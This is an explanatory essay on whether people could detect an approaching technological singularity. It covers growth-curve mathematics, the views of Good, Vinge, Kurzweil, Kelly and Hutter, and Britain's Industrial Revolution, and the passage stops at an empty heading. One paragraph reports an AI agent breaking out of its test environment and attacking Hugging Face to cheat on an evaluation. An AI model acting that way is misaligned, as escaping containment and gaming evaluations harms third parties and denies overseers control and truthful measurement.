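# Whether accelerating progress can be seen from inside, and how to tell trend from noise

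## Growth curves and what is meant by a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time when machines drive progress so fast, or in such strange directions, that people can no longer foresee where it leads. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and in 2026 company executives began to say it was already happening. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, as Kahn reported in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have said much the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says humanity is only in the "foothills" of the singularity.

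Anyone living through a period of growth has data only up to the present, and those data could be the beginning of several quite different curves. Whether such a person could tell that growth is exponential, or faster than that and heading for a singularity, depends first on what the curves look like and how long they stay similar.

### Five shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every unit of time, for example 10 a year. Because the total rises while the yearly gain stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every unit of time, as a bank account does at a fixed rate of interest, so its doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double) stays the same. For modest rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information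 Technology Policy (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the examples of an account that grows by 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3%, which doubles in about 23.

Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". At 2% a year, a quantity takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, as the philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). Thorstad also separates two meanings of "growth rate", the absolute increase and the percentage increase. Going from 1 to 2 to 4 is acceleration in absolute terms, because the second step is twice as big as the first, but the percentage rate is constant. An argument about whether progress is accelerating can go unresolved until somebody says which rate they mean.

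Growth is superexponential when the percentage growth rate rises, so that the doubling time shrinks. Hyperbolic growth is the kind of superexponential growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) applies the standard S-curve formula, the logistic curve, to knowledge, with growth proportional both to what people already know and to what is left to discover. Early on, the amount left to discover hardly changes, so the curve is close to exponential. Later that amount dwindles, and so does growth. Growth per unit of time peaks at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling.

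In the formulas below, x₀ is the starting value, r the growth rate at the start, t the time in years, and e the constant, about 2.718.

| Shape | Formula | Growth rate in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x₀(1 + rt) | falls |
| Exponential | x₀e^(rt) | stays constant |
| Superexponential (one example) | x₀e^(rt + ct²/2) | rises by a fixed amount c each year |
| Hyperbolic | x₀/(1 − rt) | rises without limit as t nears 1/r |
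| S-curve (logistic, with ceiling K) | K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−st)) | nearly constant, then falls toward zero |

(The s in the last formula is r/(1 − x₀/K), a little more than r, which makes the S-curve start at the same growth rate as the others.)

To show how long the five curves stay close to one another, this comparison starts each at 100 with an initial growth rate of 10% a year. It sets the S-curve's ceiling at 1,000 and raises the superexponential curve's growth rate by one percentage point a year.

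| Year | Linear | S-curve | Exponential | Superexponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 122 | 125 | 125 |
| 3 | 130 | 134 | 135 | 141 | 143 |
| 5 | 150 | 162 | 165 | 187 | 200 |
| 8 | 180 | 213 | 223 | 306 | 500 |
| 10 | 200 | 252 | 272 | 448 | infinite |
| 20 | 300 | 506 | 739 | 5,460 | – |
| 40 | 500 | 904 | 5,460 | 16 million | – |

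After two years the lowest and highest values are only about 4% apart, so someone whose measurements are off by 5% could mistake any of these curves for any other. The exponential and the S-curve stay hard to tell apart for longer. They differ by less than 2% at year five and by about 7% at year ten, even though the S-curve will level off at 1,000 and the exponential will keep rising. The two fastest curves are also hard to separate at first. Their values at year three are 141 and 143, although one reaches infinity at year ten and the other always stays finite.

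In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil blames this kind of resemblance for most bad long-range forecasts. He says that a short stretch of an exponential looks straight, and even sophisticated commentators simply extend the line. Within its limits, the table supports him. But a short stretch of an S-curve also looks like an exponential, so a forecaster who has learned not to think in straight lines can still mistake one for the other.

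The curves' percentage growth rates diverge sooner than their totals. At year five the linear curve is growing at 6.7% a year, the S-curve at 9.3%, the exponential still at 10%, the superexponential at 15% and the hyperbolic at 20%. A log scale makes these differences visible because equal distances on it represent equal ratios. The step from 100 to 200 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, and a line's slope shows its percentage growth rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line. Linear growth becomes less steep, an S-curve runs nearly straight and then flattens, and superexponential growth becomes steeper, turning vertical at a definite date if it is hyperbolic.

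What a straight line means depends on the scale of both axes, though. Kurzweil's milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, fall along a straight line on a chart where both axes are logarithmic and time is counted back from the present. The line means that the gaps between milestones shrink as the present approaches, which is a different claim from growth by a constant percentage. When he redraws the same data with time on an ordinary scale, nearly all the milestones fall close to the present.

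### Why an exponential never reaches a singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Kurzweil's example is 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches zero. Exponential growth has no such point, because its value is finite at every date. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many doublings, and if each takes the same time, they would take forever.

A true singularity requires infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, repeats an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on machine intelligence, that shows how this could happen. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months,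 the fourth three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, even though there are infinitely many doublings. In the hyperbolic column of the table, the doublings likewise take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, for a total of 10 years.

A shrinking doubling time isn't enough by itself to make a quantity infinite by a finite date. If successive doublings take one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the doubling time shrinks toward zero, but the total time still grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. This is roughly what Kurzweil calls double exponential growth, where the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. He claims that information technology grows this way, and he grants that the growth rates in his forecast, though extreme, stay finite.

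Sandberg discusses the equation X′ = gX^φ, where X′ is the growth per unit of time, X is the level already reached, and g is a constant. Growth is linear if the exponent φ is 0 and exponential if it is 1. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date, which is 1/((φ − 1)r) years away when growth starts at rate r. With r at 10%, that is ten years if φ is 2 (the case in the table), a hundred years if φ is 1.1, and a thousand if φ is 1.01. A formula can therefore contain a singularity that is too far off to matter to anyone alive today.

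Felten doubts that a real quantity could follow such a formula, because virtually nothing in nature or human affairs, he writes, grows superexponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments under the CITP post that human population did exactly that for a very long time, with growth rates rising from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano seems to be right, at least about the past. Neither of them expects anything to become literally infinite, and Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably forbid it. Some economists have gone further and rejected every growth equation that reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg answers that a model need not hold forever to describe the next few decades well. On that view, growth must depart from a hyperbolic formula by the date at which the formula reaches infinity, but what happens instead remains open.

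### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The early statements of the idea contain none of this mathematics. The mathematician John von Neumann, as his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, spoke of accelerating technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. He wrote of an "explosion" of machines designing better machines in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), and gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He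 thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also didn't specify how much better each generation would be or how long it would take to build, and the shape of the curve depends on both.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and shifted the emphasis to whether we can predict what comes next. He argued that once technology creates minds greater than human ones, we reach a point "where our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil, writing in 2005, emphasized the trend. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the pace of progress doubles every decade. He estimated that the twenty-first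 century would therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Writers often treat these ideas as one. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest versions support one another but the strong versions contradict one another. A forecaster who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending a smooth trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can see past that point. The forecast also contradicts Good's intelligence explosion, because the machines would speed up the trend. Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, one of which is the inflection point of an S-curve, where progress begins to slow down.

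Economists divide explosive growth more cleanly into two types. In a chapter on artificial intelligence and economic growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones define a Type I explosion as one in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, and a Type II explosion as one in which output becomes infinite in finite time. They tentatively put Kurzweil under Type I and Vinge under Type II. Vinge's label looks doubtful, because although he writes of smarter minds arriving at ever shorter intervals, he also calls the process an "exponential runaway" and names no quantity that becomes infinite. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek add a milder possibility, a trend break, in which the growth rate rises once and stays at the new level. Growth is then exponential at the higher rate, as it was after the Industrial Revolution raised the rate from near zero to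 about 2% a year.

The executives of 2026 also use the word in different senses. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who says the singularity began this year, took from Vinge the idea of science moving faster than people can keep up with. A fast enough exponential would do that without a mathematical singularity. Altman had earlier described something closer to Good's loop, though only in a "larval" form. Shivam notes in *AI singularity explained* that Altman was careful at the time to distinguish this from an AI that rewrites its own code unaided.

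### Three questions

Whether people could notice an approaching singularity is three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person crosses the point of no return while everything still seems the same as before. If the comparison holds, people might not notice the decisive moment when it happens.

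To measure it, they need a quantity worth measuring and enough data to tell which column of the table it fits. Stripe reports that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, the biggest jump the company has seen. But one such year fits a single step up to a faster rate as well as it fits a rate that will keep climbing. The jump could also be noise, meaning variation that does not come from the underlying trend.

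Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that we will only be able to identify the singularity in hindsight. In the hyperbolic column, that is too late to be useful. At year five, half the time before the singularity has passed, but the quantity has only doubled and is within 7% of a curve that never reaches infinity. By year eight, the gap between the two curves is too wide to miss, and two years are left.

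## Whether people inside an acceleration could feel it

In July 2026 Sam Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, quoted in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), said the break-out proved little, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026) also disagreed with Altman in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They argue that Vinge's definition requires machines to surpass human intelligence and improve themselves, but a model's parameters stay fixed while it runs. All these people lived through the same months, yet none of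 their arguments rests on how fast anything was growing, which may mean that growth rates are hard to sense from the inside.

### An exponential has no knee

Many people picture exponential growth as a long flat stretch, then a bend, then a steep climb. Kurzweil calls the bend the "knee of the curve" and defines it as the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach it and that growth would become explosive soon afterwards. If such a bend existed, people could watch for it.

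But where the bend appears depends on where the chart ends. Suppose a quantity is 1 in 1900 and doubles every ten years. This table shows its height on three ordinary charts, as a share of each chart's full height.

| Year | Value | Chart ending in 1960 | Chart ending in 2000 | Chart ending in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 16 | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 1960 | 64 | 100% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1980 | 256 | – | 25% | 1.6% |
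| 2000 | 1,024 | – | 100% | 6% |
| 2020 | 4,096 | – | – | 25% |
| 2040 | 16,384 | – | – | 100% |

The growth rate never changes, but on every chart the curve climbs three quarters of its height in the last 20 years, and most of what came before looks flat. The curve seems to turn sharply upward at about 1940 on a chart that ends in 1960, but at about 1980 on one that ends in 2000, where the years around 1940 look flat.

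Amit Patel, blogging as amitp (2005), wrote while reading Kurzweil's book that the knee of an exponential curve always appears near the right edge of the graph, so you always think it has just happened. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, similarly writes that extending the range of the vertical axis moves the apparent knee into the future, while shrinking it moves the knee into the past. On a log scale, the curve becomes a straight line with no knee.

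One of Patel's readers defended the knee, suggesting that it is the point where growth begins to affect most people's daily lives, which for the internet came somewhere in the 1990s. In Kurzweil's example, when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million along an identical-looking curve, with far greater consequences. This version of the knee seems right, but it depends on how growth affects people, not on the shape of the curve. Reaching it feels like a takeoff whether the growth is exponential, faster than exponential, or about to level off.

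Modis argues that growth can't have a serious impact until it reaches about 10% of its ceiling, much as a rabbit can still eat a tree seedling that is less than a tenth of its full height. In his three cases (American oil production, transistors on a chip and world population), he places the knee at 7% to 13% of the ceiling, which leaves room for at most a 14-fold increase. He concludes that nothing alarming lies ahead. That conclusion depends on assuming that every growth process is an S-curve and that its impact comes at a set fraction of the ceiling. The Arpanet example suggests that the second assumption is wrong, since the impact there came when enough people were connected, regardless of the ceiling.

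### The chart that always ends now

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, used the fact that an exponential curve has no knee to argue against the singularity itself. Wherever you stop an exponential on an ordinary chart, the end of the line looks nearly vertical, so at every date a singularity seems about to happen. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly calls the singularity a phantom that moves along with us.

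Kelly's main example is Kurzweil's straight-line chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened. The blogger Kevin Drum had noticed that the line stops about 30 years before Kurzweil's book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kelly added that if someone like Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, the line would have put the singularity in 1800.

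The trouble comes from the logarithmic horizontal axis, which measures time before the present. A log scale has no zero, so the axis never reaches the present and always has room for another step, to a year ago, a month ago, a day ago. On Kurzweil's line, the gap between one milestone and the next is very roughly half the time from the first of them to the present. A milestone from 200 years ago is followed by another about 100 years later, and by the same rule, one from two weeks ago is followed by another about a week later.

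A line like this could appear even if nothing had sped up. Suppose people at any date can name as many great events from between 100 and 1,000 years ago as from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, because memory thins out. Their chart would then run straight toward whatever year they were living in. Modis, who compiled the milestone data that Kurzweil used, raises this doubt too. A woman had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He also admits that one of his fifteen timelines came without dates, which he supplied, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that some of the data came from sources as weak as a class assignment a biology professor had posted online. In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, the historian Andrey Korotayev grants that a bias toward recent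 events can produce a series of this shape but thinks that real acceleration explains most of the pattern.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that infinity is irrelevant. His metaphor is a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, and he argued that smooth exponential growth can carry people to such a boundary. He also called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because a straight line can be extended only when time runs along an ordinary scale, and even then only if nothing is about to saturate. That answers the point about weekly inventions, but if the line can't be extended, Kurzweil's own chart, "Countdown to Singularity", can't be used to predict a singularity either. He says the chart's only purpose is to show that change accelerated in the past.

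Kelly's argument is sound for exponential growth, where every observer sees the same shape and no date is special. It fails if growth is hyperbolic, because a hyperbolic formula contains one fixed date, and observers in different centuries should all arrive at it. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, shows that the milestones fit a hyperbola far better than the exponential that Kurzweil sees in them. He treats the final date as unknown instead of counting back from the present, and finds that 2029 fits best, with milestones arriving at a rate of 2.054/(2029 − t) per year in year t. By that formula, the wait for a milestone in 1800 was about 110 years. Franklin's line would therefore have leveled off at around a century instead of falling toward zero, and he could have worked out that the date lay well ahead of him. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly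 argues in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* that an Egyptian, a Roman and a Victorian applying modern methods to economic growth would all have predicted the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two.

In practice Franklin would have struggled. Korotayev's formula, applied to the last three complete gaps between Modis's milestones before 1800, gives dates of about 1610, 2410 and 2110. Ancient milestones don't help, since moving the final date by 30 years changes the distance to an event a million years ago by 0.003%. So the date depends on the last few milestones, which memory is also most likely to distort. Korotayev thinks the pace of change will begin to slow around 2029 rather than run away.

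Kelly also argues, without relying on charts, that people going through a transition to a new level of organization can't perceive it. The first people to speak didn't know that they were inventing language, and in his story a caveman who points it out is asked whether he has been drinking. This is more an analogy than evidence, and the first speakers, unlike us, kept no records. When Kelly republished the essay some twenty years later, a reader objected that such transitions involve new rules, not the rate of growth, so one could be real and sudden even on a smooth curve. Kelly agreed that he had conflated the two ideas, and said that such a transition could come "any day now".

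### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

Hutter considers more carefully what different observers would notice during an acceleration. He imagines a simulated society of software minds, perhaps copies of human brains, whose computing power keeps growing while ordinary people watch from outside.

Suppose first that the extra computing power speeds up the whole simulated world, including both minds and their surroundings. The inhabitants would notice no change within their world. They would still have time to think "that cup is falling" before a dropped cup hit the floor. They could detect the speedup only by observing the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If the speedup were hyperbolic, an endless future inside would fit into a finite time outside, and the outside world would seem to come to a stop.

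If only the minds speed up, they do notice, because their surroundings seem to slow down. They get less new information for each hour of their own thinking but have longer to consider it, which should improve their decisions, at least up to a point. Hutter also considers the case where the surroundings speed up and the minds don't, which is closer to the position of people surrounded by fast machines. The minds then have more information for each decision but less time to think about it.

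The extra power could instead be used to add more minds. A bigger society may invent more per year, and it might even count as a superorganism whose intelligence is growing, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But no individual thinks any faster, and Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions improve as more people take part in them. The members therefore wouldn't experience an explosion, even if one were happening in their society as a whole.

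People outside would see the simulated world speed up. For a while they could record what happened and study it in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Eventually their recorders would be too slow, and they would have only coarse statistics. Even a perfect recording might not help, because an efficient society compresses its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

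Hutter therefore concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from either side, because insiders would have nothing stationary to compare themselves with and outsiders would stop understanding it before the end. He also uses chess to show that a score can go to infinity on one scale while barely rising on another. But his conclusion is about the final stage, and he accepts that until then outsiders would see thinking speed up, and perhaps intelligence rise. They could hardly overlook an explosion that kept turning more matter into computers, since they would be competing with it for resources and would eventually have nowhere to flee. Insiders could also notice the acceleration if they had a clock that didn't speed up with them.

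### Getting used to it

People in the 2020s are outsiders in Hutter's sense, and there is still plenty for them to see. They may miss it simply because they get used to things. Altman (2025) observes in *The Gentle Singularity* that people who are amazed when a machine writes a good paragraph soon wonder when it will write a good novel. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes", he writes. He expects that living through the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable", because the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

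The table above supports Altman's description of the curve. Seen from 2000, the curve is almost flat before 1960, and its value for 2040 is 16 times the height of the page. But the view is the same from 1960 or 2040, so you can't infer from a feeling that all is manageable which date you are at, or whether a singularity is coming. Altman's account is also very hard to refute. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, if the transformation can begin while life seems normal, people can treat every new capability as another sign of it.

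In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that people have adapted to AI at all. He thinks they are used to it mostly in the sense that they ignore it, adopting whatever is easy to use and taking it for granted. He admits that he hadn't found time himself to work out everything the latest models could do.

The same thing happens to people whose job is to track AI progress. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence backed by 30 countries, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers of its 2026 edition. When the first edition appeared in January 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new and nobody was sure how much they mattered. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) write that later that year millions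 of people were using these models daily without remarking on it, and abilities that would have startled people a year before were mentioned only briefly in product updates. They warn that this makes it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is improving.

Their own remedy was to compare recorded results, because the changes seemed smoother in memory than they had been. Over the same months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. The length of software task that the best systems could complete half the time had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. The three writers also found that a yearly report was too slow for its subject, so they published an early update.

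### Clocks that don't speed up

Bengio and colleagues noticed the pace because they fell behind within a year, a fixed human interval. This is consistent with the argument that an exponential looks the same everywhere. Keith Duggar, another reader of Patel's blog, pointed out that an exponential does have some scale, because it has a characteristic time. That time is in effect the doubling time, and anyone whose own pace stays constant can measure it.

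Biological people have many such clocks. They need to sleep every night, they spend a dozen years at school and perhaps forty at work, and they rarely live past 100. A legislature can take years to pass a law. Faster computers do little to shorten most of these timespans, so people can use them as the clock that Hutter's insiders lack. Kurzweil uses the human generation this way when he remarks that a generation of technology used to last longer than a human one and now lasts only a few years.

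People can also use fixed intervals to tell whether the doubling time is shrinking. In the earlier hyperbolic example, the quantity starts at 100, grows at an initial rate of 10% a year, and becomes infinite at year ten. A student who begins a four-year degree at year zero sees the quantity rise by two thirds before graduating, while one who begins at year five sees it grow fivefold. If growth were exponential, both would see it rise by 49%. A legislature that spends two years on a law sees the hyperbolic quantity grow by a quarter if it starts work at year zero, and triple if it starts at year seven.

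Seeing this, however, requires comparing two cohorts. If a single class of students finds its courses out of date by graduation, it has learned only that the doubling time is short, which could have been true for decades. People who feel unable to keep up may be right that change is fast without knowing whether it is accelerating.

Whether people feel an acceleration also depends on which events they count. Modis calculates that people born in the 1940s could witness three of his milestones in an 80-year life, more than anyone before or after them. But someone who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s saw electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and computers spread, and might well have considered their own life more eventful.

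The speed of human thought might also change. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, and says that the changes will seem to rupture history only from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". People whose thinking sped up along with their tools would be like those in Hutter's simulated world, where progress feels no faster than before. They could still detect the acceleration by watching events outside, because the sun would seem to take longer and longer to rise.

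## What people noticed during the Industrial Revolution

Britain's Industrial Revolution, which historians usually date from about 1760 to 1830, is the best-documented case of people living through a lasting rise in the growth rate. Most of them seem not to have noticed. E. A. Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that anyone in a British street in the 1790s knew that France was having a revolution, but would have been astonished to learn that Britain was having one too. The leading economists of the time also missed it, and they had good reasons to think such a rise in growth was impossible.

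### Why economists expected growth to stop

Adam Smith in effect expected growth to follow an S-curve, ending once a country had acquired the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and position allowed. Wages and profits would then both be low. He judged how close a country was to that limit by its interest rates, which fall as profitable investments run out. The English government could borrow at 3% and the Dutch at 2%, so Smith placed Holland near its limit and England a little further off, as Wrigley (2003) recounts in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*.

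Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow exponentially, while the food supply grows linearly at best. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that land would limit growth. To feed more people, farmers must either plow poorer land or put more labor and capital into the land they have, and either way each addition yields less than the one before.

Wrigley thinks all three described the economy they knew correctly. Food, wool, leather and timber came from the land. Iron and transport also depended on land indirectly, because smelters burned charcoal and horses ate fodder. Making more iron required more woodland, which left less land for grain. Coal removed this limit, because it holds energy that plants stored over millions of years. By one historian's rule of thumb, burning a ton of coal a year frees a hectare of land that would otherwise be needed to grow fuel. Britain mined over 20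 million tons a year in the early nineteenth century, so by that rule coal was freeing an area nearly as large as Great Britain.

Smith and Ricardo would probably have had trouble seeing how much the economy was coming to depend on coal. Coal already supplied half the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century, and about four fifths a hundred years later, according to Wrigley's figures in a VoxEU article. But scholars worked out those shares only recently. For a long time, too, coal replaced only firewood, and muscles did most of the mechanical work until steam engines could turn heat into motion.

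Smith also had a precedent in the Netherlands, which had grown rich in much the same way a century earlier and then stalled. The share of its people living in towns of 5,000 or more fell from about 34% in 1700 to under 30% in 1800, by which time England's share had reached 27.5%. It was sensible to forecast England's future from the most similar country, but Smith wrongly assumed that the limit on growth would stay the same.

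Some historians of economics think these writers saw the end of growth as so distant that it may have been only a theoretical device. Britain could also postpone it by importing food grown on other countries' land. *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* describes foreign trade as the only effective escape in Ricardo's scheme, one that landlords obstructed by supporting tariffs on grain. But in the middle of the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill still thought that diminishing returns from land must eventually hold back manufacturing too. According to Wrigley, Karl Marx's generation was the first to fully grasp that output was rising fast and would probably keep rising.

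### Machines, towns and wages

Other people did see a transformation. Patrick Colquhoun, who had studied the cotton industry in the 1780s, wrote in 1814 that nobody could contemplate the progress of British manufacturing over the last thirty years "without wonder and astonishment". He added that its speed "exceeds all credibility". He was looking at steam engines and textile machinery, and the Open University course that quotes him notes his selective emphasis on cotton.

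Robert Owen, who managed cotton mills in Scotland, wrote in 1815 about what factory work was doing to people's character. Charles Babbage based his 1832 book on machinery and manufactures on visits to workshops. In an 1835 account of James Watt's steam engine, Edward Baines listed the cotton mills that adopted it, starting with Nottinghamshire in 1785, Manchester in 1789 and Glasgow in 1792. The poet William Wordsworth wrote in *The Excursion* (1814) of "an inventive Age" and of hamlets swelling into huge towns. He was right about the towns, as England accounted for about 70% of Europe's urban growth in the second half of the eighteenth century with only 8% of its people.

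These observers would have found much less to write about in average income. According to research by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, summarized by the technology policy institute ITIF (2020), wages rose by only 12% between 1770 and 1820. At that rate, a worker would earn about 9% more after forty years, a gain that one bad harvest could hide.

Parliament rejected a census in 1753 as "subversive of the last remains of English liberty", and Britain had no official population count until 1801, so no one could look up whether the population was growing. Arnold Toynbee's *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England* (1884) describes the wild estimates and great controversy that resulted. Richard Price, who took part in the dispute, argued that the population had been falling, when it was growing.

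Toynbee's lectures made the phrase "industrial revolution" familiar in English. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui had used it in the 1830s, but even that was half a century after the first steam-powered cotton mills.

### How the growth figures shrank

In the twentieth century, economists made the first estimates of growth for the whole period. In *British Economic Growth* (1962), Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole found that growth accelerated markedly from the 1780s. Crafts and Knick Harley revised the figures downward in the 1980s and again in 1992, and Stephen Broadberry and colleagues rebuilt them from farm, industry and service records in 2015. The table shows annual growth in total output, in percent. The first column of estimates comes from Charles Feinstein, who relied on Deane and Cole. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Crafts compares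 these estimates with figures based on the 2015 work.

| Period | Based on Deane and Cole | Crafts and Harley | Based on Broadberry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1760–1800 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1830–1860 | 2.5 | – | 2.4 (to 1856) |

In the older figures, the growth rate jumps after 1800 and then levels off. In the newest ones, it rises a little in every period, so total output grew slightly faster than exponentially.

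Much of this growth went to supporting a larger population. Deane and Cole estimated that output per person rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831, while Crafts's 1985 estimates imply 29%. At the first rate, output per person would double in about 80 years, and at the second in about 200. Crafts put growth in output per person at 0.01% a year from 1760 to 1780, 0.35% from 1780 to 1801, and 0.52% from 1801 to 1831. The 2015 figures reprinted in Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022) are somewhat higher: 0.19% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 0.44% in the second, and 0.74% in the first half of the nineteenth.

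The early estimates went wrong partly because Deane and Cole had to use stand-ins for output they couldn't observe. Harley, in a review essay on their *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, explains that they based the trend for farming and services, nearly three quarters of their eighteenth-century index, mainly on population. For industries that traded abroad, they added up imports and exports, so the index speeds up in the 1780s because foreign trade did. Yet their own chapter on textiles shows output growing by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their manufacturing index more than doubled. For the early nineteenth century, they adjusted money incomes for inflation with an unsuitable price index, which exaggerated growth further.

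Walther Hoffmann's older index of industrial production had a different flaw. He assumed that industries without data had grown at the average rate of those with data, which raised the effective weight of cotton and iron from about 6% to 12% each. He came close to judging all of industry by its most spectacular parts, as Colquhoun had.

Not everyone accepts the revised picture. Gregory Clark, using incomes instead of output, finds that people in the Industrial Revolution were no better off than their ancestors 400 years earlier. That would mean even less growth in the preceding centuries than Broadberry's team believes. Maxine Berg, Pat Hudson and Peter Temin object that innovation reached well beyond textiles and iron. The figures will probably change again, but the gradual version has strong support. Pol Antràs and Joachim Voth used wages, profits and prices to check Crafts and Harley's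 productivity estimates and found them plausible. In a later survey, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts again finds a gradual acceleration and no "take-off".

### Fast industries in a slow average

The economic historian Joel Mokyr used simple arithmetic, which Wrigley repeats, to explain how Colquhoun's astonishment and a nearly flat average could both be right. Suppose a modern sector makes up 10% of the economy and grows at 4% a year, while everything else grows at 1%. Mokyr calculated that the two parts would be equal in size after 74 years. Filling in the years between gives this table.

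| Year | Size of modern sector (start = 1) | Its share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 25 | 2.7 | 19% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 32% | 2.0% |
| 74 | 18 | 49% | 2.5% |

The national growth rate rises only because the fast sector becomes a larger part of the total, not because either sector accelerates. In the first 25 years it rises by about 0.3 percentage points, while someone living in a mill town would see the local industry nearly triple.

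Growth was more uneven across the real sectors than across Mokyr's hypothetical ones. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew about 23-fold and iron output 4.5-fold, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. In the first half of the nineteenth century, output per worker rose by 1.23% a year in industry but by 0.1% in farming, which still employed almost a third of the workforce in 1801.

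Steam power is an even better example because people now associate it so closely with the period. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, puts the steam power in use at about 35,000 horsepower in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, which is growth of about 5% a year, or a doubling every 14 years. But it started from very little, and water power long remained cheaper for most users. G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that if Watt had never improved the steam engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. Until 1830, steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Over the next thirty years, as companies built the railways, it added 0.24 percentage points a year.

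### What better statistics would have revealed

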